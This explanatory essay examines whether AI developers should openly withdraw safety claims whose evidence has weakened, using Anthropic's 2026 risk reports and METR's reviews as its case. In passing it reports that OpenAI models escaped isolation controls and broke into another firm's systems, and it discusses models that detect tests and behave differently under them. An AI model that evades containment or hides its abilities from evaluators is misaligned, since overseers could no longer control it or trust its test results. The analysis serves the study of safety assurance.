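# Should AI developers openly withdraw safety claims they can no longer support?

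## How a safety claim loses its support

An assurance claim is a developer's public statement, meant for others to rely on, that a system is safe enough or lacks some dangerous capability. Aerospace and nuclear companies have made such claims for decades. The companies that build the most capable AI models now make them too, usually in the documents that accompany a new release. A typical claim is that the catastrophic risk from a model is very low. Many are narrower "rule-out claims" that the model lacks a named dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. Customers and governments base decisions on these claims, and few can check the evidence themselves.

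The evidence for a safety claim can weaken after publication, while the claim stays in print and may well still be true. The developer could then say openly that the claim has lost its support and relabel it as a best guess, or it could keep the claim and add a caveat. Which it should do depends heavily on the difference between whether a claim is true and whether anyone has good grounds for it, which people tend to blur in ordinary speech.

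### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers' standard way of setting out the grounds for a safety claim is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal beginning of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965; car makers, hospitals and high-rise builders adopted them later. For advanced AI, they are still largely an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as an "aspirational north star".

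*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

People most easily overlook the argument, though a rule-out claim depends heavily on it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual reasoning for such a claim. A team of experts first lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a disaster. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real ones either. If the model still fails after engineers train it to do the proxy tasks as well as it can, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability. But this conclusion rests on three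 assumptions that the test score doesn't measure: that the training brought out what the model can do, that the model stays as incapable once people are using it, and that the experts were about as inventive as real attackers would be.

### What a defeater does

A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if it stands, breaks the link between evidence and a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is the possibility of wind shear or turbulence higher up. If the operator's evidence is a correct reading from a gauge on the ground, the operator can no longer infer calm air at altitude from calm air at ground level. The drone might still fly safely, but the reading does little to support the claim that it can.

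Safety engineers took the idea and its vocabulary from philosophy. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, an undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence unreliable, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference from the evidence to the claim. The wind shear is an undercutting defeater. The distinction that matters most for the present question is the one Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) draw in *Assurance 2.0* between evidence that contradicts a claim and evidence that is too weak for the confidence the claim needs.

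*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an AI model. The top claim, that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rests on two lower claims, that the model would not help attackers carry out familiar kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds. A claim becomes FALSE if a defeater contradicts it outright, and UNSUPPORTED if a defeater only casts doubt on it and the doubt survives investigation. When a claim becomes UNSUPPORTED, so does every claim that depends on it, including the top claim.

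Under this method, if investigators can neither confirm nor refute a doubt, called a defeater, the claim stays UNSUPPORTED. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof and cannot keep a claim supported by leaving a doubt unexamined. This strict rule suits a case in which every part is necessary. If several independent arguments lead to the same conclusion, a developer might lose one and still have adequate grounds. Barrett and colleagues mention this possibility but do not work it out.

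### False, unsupported, or never supported

A published safety claim can be false, lose its support, or never have been well supported. Suppose a drone operator announces that the wind is safe for a flight. If the drone crashes in that wind, the claim was false. If the operator learns of wind shear after the announcement, the claim has lost its support. If the operator never measured the wind, the claim was never well supported, whether or not the drone crashes.

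A safety claim can lose its support when an event disproves it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around controls that should have isolated them and broke into another company's systems. The incident disproved any claim that those controls would contain those models.

A safety claim can lose its support without any visible event, so outsiders usually have no way to notice. Even the developer can miss it. Gohar and colleagues point out that existing schemes for monitoring a safety case depend on triggers that someone specified in advance, and that staff who leave take their knowledge of earlier doubts with them.

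Critics of current AI practice suspect that many claims belong in the third group. A case can fail from the start because it assumes its own conclusion or offers too little evidence, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists both faults among those that occur in practice. Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI developers present a model as safe because they tested the finished product and found no problem, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

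Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of their cyber safety case, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. They doubt that developers can be that confident in judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more components.

A developer who withdraws a safety claim is admitting a mistake in publishing it if the evidence was never there, but not if the evidence was good at the time and has since become outdated. In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart, since a flaw discovered today may have been there all along.

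### Why support runs out

The best-known cause in AI is the saturated evaluation, a test on which models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) similarly defines saturation for ability tests in general as the point at which differences in score no longer separate models of different capability. Developers make a rule-out claim when they infer from a model's failure on proxy tasks that it cannot do the real task. Once a model passes the proxy tasks, the claim loses its support, but passing does not show the claim to be false, because the proxy tasks may be much easier than the real one. Anthropic reached this point with most of its automated tests of AI research ability for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from the model's published safety report reproduced in the newsletter *The Memo*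 (2026).

If an earlier, weaker model failed a test that worked, that failure is still evidence about that model even after newer models saturate the test. A safety claim based on the failure loses its support when the developer applies it to a newer model or words it to cover all its models. A test can still provide information after its scores saturate, and the same work on saturation looks for ways to estimate a model's ability from the transcripts of its attempts.

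A model that recognises tests may behave differently during them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, but can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that doesn't. A claim that a model can't do something therefore assumes cooperation if it rests only on such tests. Evidence that the model can tell when it is being tested weakens that assumption, and can also weaken claims based on earlier results, which relied on the same assumption.

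A safety claim can lose its support when the product changes but the evidence isn't updated. Users may get a different version from the one the developer tested, connect the model to new tools, or find new ways around its safeguards. Lee and colleagues add that many companies build products on models that other firms maintain and may update without notice. Such a company can lose the grounds for its own safety claim without changing anything itself.

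Finally, someone may find an error in the test behind a claim. Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check turned up 11 answers, on a test of web research, that the model had reached in unintended ways. The company blocked the leaks and reran the problems. The model still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Only the figure needed correcting in that case, and the conclusion survived, but an error in a test that a safety claim depends on could remove the whole basis for the claim.

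### The difference in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how far a claim can lose support while remaining more likely true than not. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. On the developer's test, a dangerous model looks safe 5% of the time and a safe model looks safe 90% of the time.

Imagine 1,000 such models. Of the 200 dangerous ones, 10 look safe on the test, as do 720 of the 800 safe ones. Of these 730 safe-looking models, 10 are dangerous, so a safe-looking result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 1.4%. The result is 18 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and this ratio is all the support the test provides. A developer who gets this result has a reason to publish the claim "very low risk".

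Now suppose the developer applies the claim to a new model on which the test is saturated. The result would be the same whether or not the model was dangerous, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of danger goes back to 20%. This assumes the same starting point for the new model, though it should probably be higher if the model is more capable. "Not dangerous" is still the better guess, by four to one, but the test no longer supports "very low risk". A bad result on a working test would instead raise the chance of danger above the starting point, to about 70%, because 190 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones would look dangerous.

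A safety claim can also lose only part of its support. If recognising the test lets dangerous models look safe 50% of the time instead of 5%, a model that looks safe still has about a 12% chance of being dangerous. A real developer will also have other evidence, so it seldom has to return to its starting estimate of the risk when one test proves unreliable.

The example's 5% chance that a dangerous model looks safe is hard to achieve. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 prompts. On one public set of 313 harmful requests, such a model would give no harmful answers 73% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest set in the comparison has 2,100. If the example used 73% instead of 5%, a safe-looking result would lower the chance of danger only from 20% to about 17%.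 A claim of very low risk based on that result would have lacked support from the day it was published.

How much the move from 1.4% to 20% matters depends on how well safeguards prevent a dangerous model from causing a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. To stay within that limit, a developer's safeguards can fail for about one in 14 dangerous models if the chance that a model is dangerous is 1.4%, but for only one in 200 if it is 20%.

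"Very low risk" is a statement about chances, so it is not obvious whether such a claim has become unsupported or false. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety claim to a weather forecast, in which the forecast of sun is separate from the forecaster's 95% confidence in it. If "very low risk" describes the model, it may be true of a harmless model regardless of what anyone knows. If it reports the developer's estimate of the danger, and that estimate is now 20%, the claim is false. Developers rarely make clear in their published claims which they mean.

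### What a developer can do next

A developer in this position has four options. It can say nothing, which leaves readers planning for a risk of 1.4% when the developer's own estimate is 20%. It can keep the claim with a caveat, saying that the risk remains very low but that the main test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. It can replace the claim with a best-guess statement, saying openly that the model is probably not dangerous but that the developer cannot currently show this. Or it can act as if the claim were false and apply the stronger safeguards that its policy reserves for dangerous models.

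The developer would make the replacement visible by issuing an open withdrawal, a public notice that a named earlier claim is no longer supported, with the reason and what replaces it. Clymer and colleagues recommend a similar step for regulated AI, where auditors would revoke a certificate if new evidence invalidated the safety case. Most published claims about AI models have no certificate to revoke, so the company that made them decides whether to withdraw them.

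The dispute is mainly over whether the developer should keep the claim with a caveat or replace it with a best guess. Silence is hard to defend once the developer knows of the problem, and the developer can act as if the claim were false with either wording. Both wordings can disclose the same facts about the failed test. With a caveat, though, the developer still asserts in the main sentence that the risk is very low, and readers have to decide how much the caveat weakens that assertion, whereas replacing the claim withdraws it.

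## How Anthropic's claims about automated research changed in 2026

Throughout 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the public that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its concern was that a model able to do research on its own might advance a technical field faster than anyone could adjust, and that in AI research each model could help build a more capable one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, describes two ways this could go wrong. People in control of the models could upset the balance of power within and between countries, or models with dangerous goals of their own could cause catastrophic harm.

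The wording of the claim and the evidence behind it both changed several times between February and November. An outside evaluator reviewed the claim twice and saw unpublished documents, so some of what Anthropic published can be compared with what it wrote in private.

### A survey in place of the tests

The February report was the first under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The report rated four kinds of risk. Automated research got the lowest rating, "very low". Sabotage by a model and help with known chemical or biological weapons both got "very low but not negligible". Help with novel weapons got "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

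Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research depended almost entirely on its judgment that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not do the work. For known weapons, Anthropic also cited automatic filters, vetting of certain users and rewards for people who find ways around its safeguards. For automated research, it listed only continued monitoring of the model's research ability and continued checks for dangerous goals, neither of which would slow down a model that could already automate research.

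Anthropic stated this rule-out claim more strongly in the report's summary table than in its body. The table describes Opus 4.6 as "far from being able to fully automate" research work in key fields, while the body describes it only as "not at (or very close to)" that point. The rating is also lower in the table ("very low") than in the body ("low for the time being").

By February, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software that runs it. Anthropic wrote in summary that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

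Several steps connect that survey to the "very low" risk rating. If staff don't think the model can replace a junior researcher, it probably can't, and so it can't automate AI research as a whole. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other sciences, so a model that can't automate AI research presumably can't automate biology either. If no field is close to full automation, the risk is very low. If any of these steps is doubtful, the survey may not support the rating.

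Anthropic chose to keep the claim with a caveat, one of the four options open to a developer whose evidence weakens. It disclosed the saturation, but the only hint of it in the summary table is under future plans, where the company hopes to develop new methods "especially as current methods saturate". Anthropic did not qualify the rating itself, though it evidently could have, since it qualified the one for novel weapons.

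### METR agrees with the claim and faults the evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began its official review of this part of the report on 6 March and released it in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but finds that Anthropic's report doesn't give enough evidence to show this.

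METR could hold both views because it rated each claim on three separate criteria. "Adequacy of information" concerns whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities it could easily have cleared up. "Analytical rigor" concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic was realistic about how strong its evidence was. "Agreement" concerns whether METR thinks there is strong evidence for the claim, in the report or anywhere else. A claim can therefore rate poorly on rigor but well on agreement if good evidence for it exists but the developer didn't use it.

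METR graded rigour and information as "sufficient", "significant issues" or "critical issues". A significant issue creates meaningful doubt about all or part of a claim but does not change the report's main conclusion. A critical issue would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion, and METR found none. It rated the four claims most relevant here as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's agreement |
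|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models pose a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

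METR accepted Anthropic's premise about the model's abilities and its conclusion about the risk, but was unsure whether the conclusion followed from the premise. Safety engineers call this kind of flaw in an inference an undercutting defeater.

The flaw was in the words "fully automate". METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically long before it could do all of it. Models might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction. Such a speed-up could cause the dangers Anthropic described, and a survey about replacing junior researchers might not give enough warning of it.

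### The problems with the survey

The lowest answer to the survey's main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 49% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 20% would have given Anthropic a unanimous result, even though in the worked example earlier, a 20% chance that a model was dangerous was far too high for a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

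METR also doubted that staff could answer well even with better options. Its randomised trials of how AI tools affect software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of what AI does for their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated the most it could do with better tools.

The survey's framing may also have lowered the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safeguard level in or out, and in the table with the main question they were asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR classed both the framing and the small number of respondents as minor issues.

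Five of the 16 respondents did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become "more pessimistic" about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that the company put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk, some of whom might also have misread the question. Checking only the higher answers could lower the survey's estimate of the model but not raise it.

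One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. METR considered the miscount a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. It thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

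METR expected Anthropic to correct this error and to add the word "modest" to the report's description of improvements to the model's software. It so prepared two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed Anthropic would make both changes. METR graded the evidence "sufficient" for information only in the second review. It released both and told readers to rely on the first, so the original error stayed on record.

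The correction changed how Anthropic described the evidence and did not require it to change the claim. It also made little difference to the claim's support, because 15 answers of "under 50%" provide about as little information as 16. The survey's design had more serious faults, which rewording the results could not fix.

### Evidence that arrived after the claim

METR agreed that the risk was very low largely because of evidence outside Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. Anthropic had also sent it some unpublished material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not enough without the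 outside evidence.

Much of that outside evidence, such as months of uneventful use, did not exist when Anthropic made the claim in February. On METR's account, then, the published case was too weak from the start, and the claim gained support later, mostly from other people's tests and experience. If Anthropic had openly withdrawn the claim in May, it would have had to explain both that its original evidence was inadequate and that better evidence had since appeared. It could equally have kept the claim and replaced the old evidence with the new.

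The same thing had happened in March with Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Uneventful use of a model is real evidence, but developers don't yet have that evidence when they most need it, which is when they decide whether to release the model or start using it internally. The February claim and METR's review of it covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April.

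In June, the next model in that line, Claude Mythos 5, exceeded METR's tests as well. Before its release, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still believed that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" advanced research projects lasting several weeks, based on the general trend in model abilities, mistakes it saw the model make, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

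METR's statement is close to a good example of how to state a best guess. METR used "likely" to mark its opinion as an opinion, admitted that its tests alone could not establish the point, and said that it would need more hard tasks to do so. However, METR was evaluating another organisation's product, so it had less to lose from the admission than the company selling it.

### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The 186-page report describes the company's models as of 15 July. The commentator Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

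Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as the same rating as before, held "with noticeably less conviction" because the company's best task-based tests had saturated. The rating matches the body of the February report, which had "low for the time being", but that report's summary table had "very low", so a reader who compares only the headline ratings would see a higher risk rating in August. Either way, Anthropic again claimed that the risk was low, with a stronger caveat than before.

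The public argument had moved closer to the question METR raised in May. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code in its products and systems, and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A figure for overall speed includes the effect of partial automation, which the February survey had missed. Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for automated AI research by then, so the two reports tested the models against different standards.

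Two other ratings changed more clearly. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) renames the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and rates the risk "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic supports the new rating with eight claims, many of them expressed as matters of degree. For example, it considers hidden, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and says it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The limitations section lists possibilities that could undermine these claims, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow larger.

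Anthropic made a weaker claim and still presented it as supported. None of the four options quite describes this change, because Anthropic did more than add a caveat to "very low" and did not relabel the claim as a guess. The new rating also concerned different models, chiefly Mythos 5 and one labeled Model 2 in the report, so it does not imply that "very low but not negligible" had been wrong for Opus 4.6.

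The chemical and biological rating is a clearer case of a developer going back on an earlier claim. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests and answers, and revised its estimate of the risk from known weapons. The February report had listed those filters first among its protections against such weapons, so the gap removed part of the claim's basis, regardless of what anyone did with the models during that time.

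This was the closest of the August changes to an open withdrawal. Anthropic identified an earlier estimate, explained why it no longer held and gave a new estimate. But an open withdrawal also has to be prominent enough to reach people who relied on the old estimate, and ai.rud.is describes the revision as "quiet".

### The public and private wording

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks.

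METR had much better access for automated research, where it saw a large amount of unpublished data as well as the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

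The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force from July, which has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in its models' overall abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI doing the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

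The important threshold was therefore a factor of two, and Anthropic described where it stood differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two accounts. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

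Anthropic's public wording matched its best estimate, so it did not misreport what the company believed. But estimates of this kind are uncertain by at least several tenths, so an estimate of 1.97 can't show that the true figure is below two. Even if the estimate was biased upward, as Anthropic thought, there was a substantial chance that the true figure was already above two, and the evidence supported at most a claim that it probably wasn't yet.

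Anthropic chose not to state publicly the caveat in its private report that the models might have crossed the threshold. Readers of the public sentence could not tell how close the models were to the threshold. A few extra words would have made the sentence a best-guess statement.

METR's two conclusions are compatible. Models are supposed to reach an early-warning threshold before the danger is high, so a model can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low. By November, METR still considered it sound to say that the risk from the July models was low, but no longer thought anyone could rule out that they had crossed the threshold.

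### How METR measured the acceleration

The main evidence came from a separate investigation that METR published on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

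METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure comes partly from an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

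METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The figure of 1.9 may overstate Anthropic's position relative to its threshold. Under the threshold, current progress is compared with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, whereas METR used an average over 19 months. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, the ratio is too high. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. Anthropic's tests were also becoming saturated, the same problem that had led the company to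 rely on a survey in February.

Staff opinion again played a part, but a smaller one. In informal Slack polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that the figure is less far-fetched than it sounds.

Cotra's calculation treats a model's abilities as depending on both computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If methods account for half of normal progress, they have to improve three times as fast, because tripling one half and leaving the other unchanged doubles the total. If they account for two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

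Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the pace with the same computing power would then require labour to become four times as productive. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the required gain to about tenfold. A reported 12-fold gain for individuals could therefore be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. However, this consistency depends heavily on the assumptions and does not make the polls reliable.

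Outsiders can't check most of what METR relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help a competitor move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

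Commercial secrecy is a reasonable motive here, since Anthropic says a recipe for faster AI research could be dangerous. But even if Anthropic and METR have adequate support for a claim, or good reason to abandon one, the public has to take METR's word for it. METR considered this far from ideal. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

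Anthropic's own published figures had been moving in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that about six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5. That was consistent with a speed-up of two times, but a reader could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

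### The November statement

At the start of November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cotra reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before such a sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. A day later, Cotra argued from METR's report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already met the threshold.

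On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the first condition is that the company observes or expects a doubling.

On these grounds, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its earlier statements were wrong. If the company met the threshold in November because of what it expected from future models, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still have been correct in August. That claim is harder to reconcile with METR's view that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not address this disagreement in its stated grounds.

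With this statement, Anthropic comes closest to acting as if the claim were false. It declared the capability threshold met without waiting for proof that its current models had doubled the pace of research, and such a declaration is supposed to bring stronger safeguards. How much the declaration changed in practice depends on what the rewritten policy requires once the company meets the threshold. Anthropic also made the declaration in a document that carries legal liability for misleading investors, whereas its February and August ratings did not appear in such a document.

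## The case for open withdrawal

People who favour open withdrawal expect published safety claims to be adequately supported as well as true. They can argue that a claim without that support misleads readers even if it is true, that some readers will make worse decisions because of it, and that researchers can't work on a gap nobody has told them about. Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research may well have been true, but by this standard it would also need adequate support.

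### What a speaker vouches for

Philosophers disagree about when a person may assert something. Smith (2022) compares two answers in *Two accounts of assertion*. On the knowledge account, which Timothy Williamson made prominent, people should assert only what they know. On the justified belief account, which Smith prefers, they should assert only what they justifiably believe. The second rule is more lenient because a justified belief can be false. Neither rule permits an assertion merely because it is true.

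Even a very high probability may not be enough to justify an unqualified claim. In one of Smith's examples, Bruce holds a ticket in a large, fair lottery and is waiting for the result. A friend who hasn't heard the result tells him, "Your ticket has lost." The friend is almost certainly right, but Bruce will naturally assume that the friend has inside information. When he learns that the friend was only going by the odds, he may well think the friend should have kept quiet. He would not have objected to "Your ticket has almost certainly lost."

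Once its test is saturated, the developer in the earlier worked example is in the friend's position. "This model is not dangerous" is still the better guess, by four to one, but readers will assume the developer learned this by testing the model. The developer can give the same opinion without creating that false impression by saying, "This model is probably not dangerous, but we can't currently show this."

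Smith also discusses sentences such as "It's raining but I don't know that it's raining." Such a sentence could be true, but nobody can properly assert it, because people who learn that they don't know something lose their justification for believing it. "The risk is very low, but our evidence doesn't show that" has much the same form. A developer with other good evidence can avoid this problem, but it should then state that evidence in its caveat.

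Kneer and Marsili report in *The truth about assertion and retraction* that experiments on ordinary speakers mostly favour the justified belief account. An early experiment by John Turri pointed the other way. Most participants thought that Maria, whose inventory wrongly listed a certain watch, should not tell a guest that she owned it. But Kneer and Marsili conclude from later work that people generally accept a false statement if the speaker had good reason to believe it. In one study, participants' views on whether a character could properly make a claim depended almost entirely on whether they thought she had good grounds. If this is right, the public will forgive a developer more readily for an honest mistake than for a confident claim made without good grounds.

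### From "don't say it" to "take it back"

A rule against unsupported assertions does not obviously apply to a developer that made its claim months ago, when the evidence was good. The developer followed the rule then and may not have repeated the claim since.

Smith's account partly supports open withdrawal. Smith distinguishes prospective retraction, in which speakers no longer stand by what they said, from retrospective retraction, in which they admit that they should not have said it. For example, a shopper says that a couch is red, and someone points out that a red light is shining on it. The shopper should now stop saying that the couch is red, although it may be. But if told that they should never have said so, the shopper can fairly protest that they had no way to know about the light.

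On the justified belief account, a newly discovered defeater calls only for prospective withdrawal, so a developer can withdraw a claim when its test saturates without admitting fault. On the stricter knowledge account, the shopper should not have said the couch was red, because the shopper never knew its colour. On either account, the shopper has no excuse for ignoring Bruce and telling another friend that the couch is red, since Bruce can justly object that the shopper has no reason to believe it. A developer likewise loses its excuse if it learns of a defeater and then repeats the claim in a new report.

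This leaves open whether a speaker who has quietly stopped believing a claim must say so. Kneer and Marsili review experiments that suggest the speaker need not. In one, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and an email then shows that he is in Berkeley. Participants thought it appropriate for Sally to take back her statement, but did not think she was required to.

*Retraction in public settings* (Almagro, Bordonaba-Plou and Villanueva, 2023) tested whether people expect more of public statements than of private ones. In one story, a former professional says that the basketball player Luka Dončić is too slow to become a top player. Some participants read that the remark was made on prime-time television, others that it was made at a friend's house. Dončić then becomes a star. In a first experiment, 69 students felt more strongly that speakers should retract public statements than private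 ones. For one factual statement, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 3.4 in the private version and 4.8 in the public one.

This evidence only modestly supports a duty to withdraw safety claims. In the first experiment, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance for factual statements alone, which are the closest match to safety claims. A second experiment, with 361 adults, again found that people thought it more reasonable for an audience to ask for a retraction when the statement was public. But in both experiments, the statements had turned out to be wrong or the speakers had changed their standards. Neither experiment included a claim that had lost its support but might still be true.

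A duty to retract follows from the duty not to assert what one cannot support only if we add a premise about what silence does to other people. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Shannon, who says that Albert will arrive in 15 minutes. Albert then texts her that he is stuck at work, and she tells nobody. An hour later someone asks, and she casually mentions the text. Shannon was honest when she first spoke, but she now risks losing her standing as someone whose word others can rely on.

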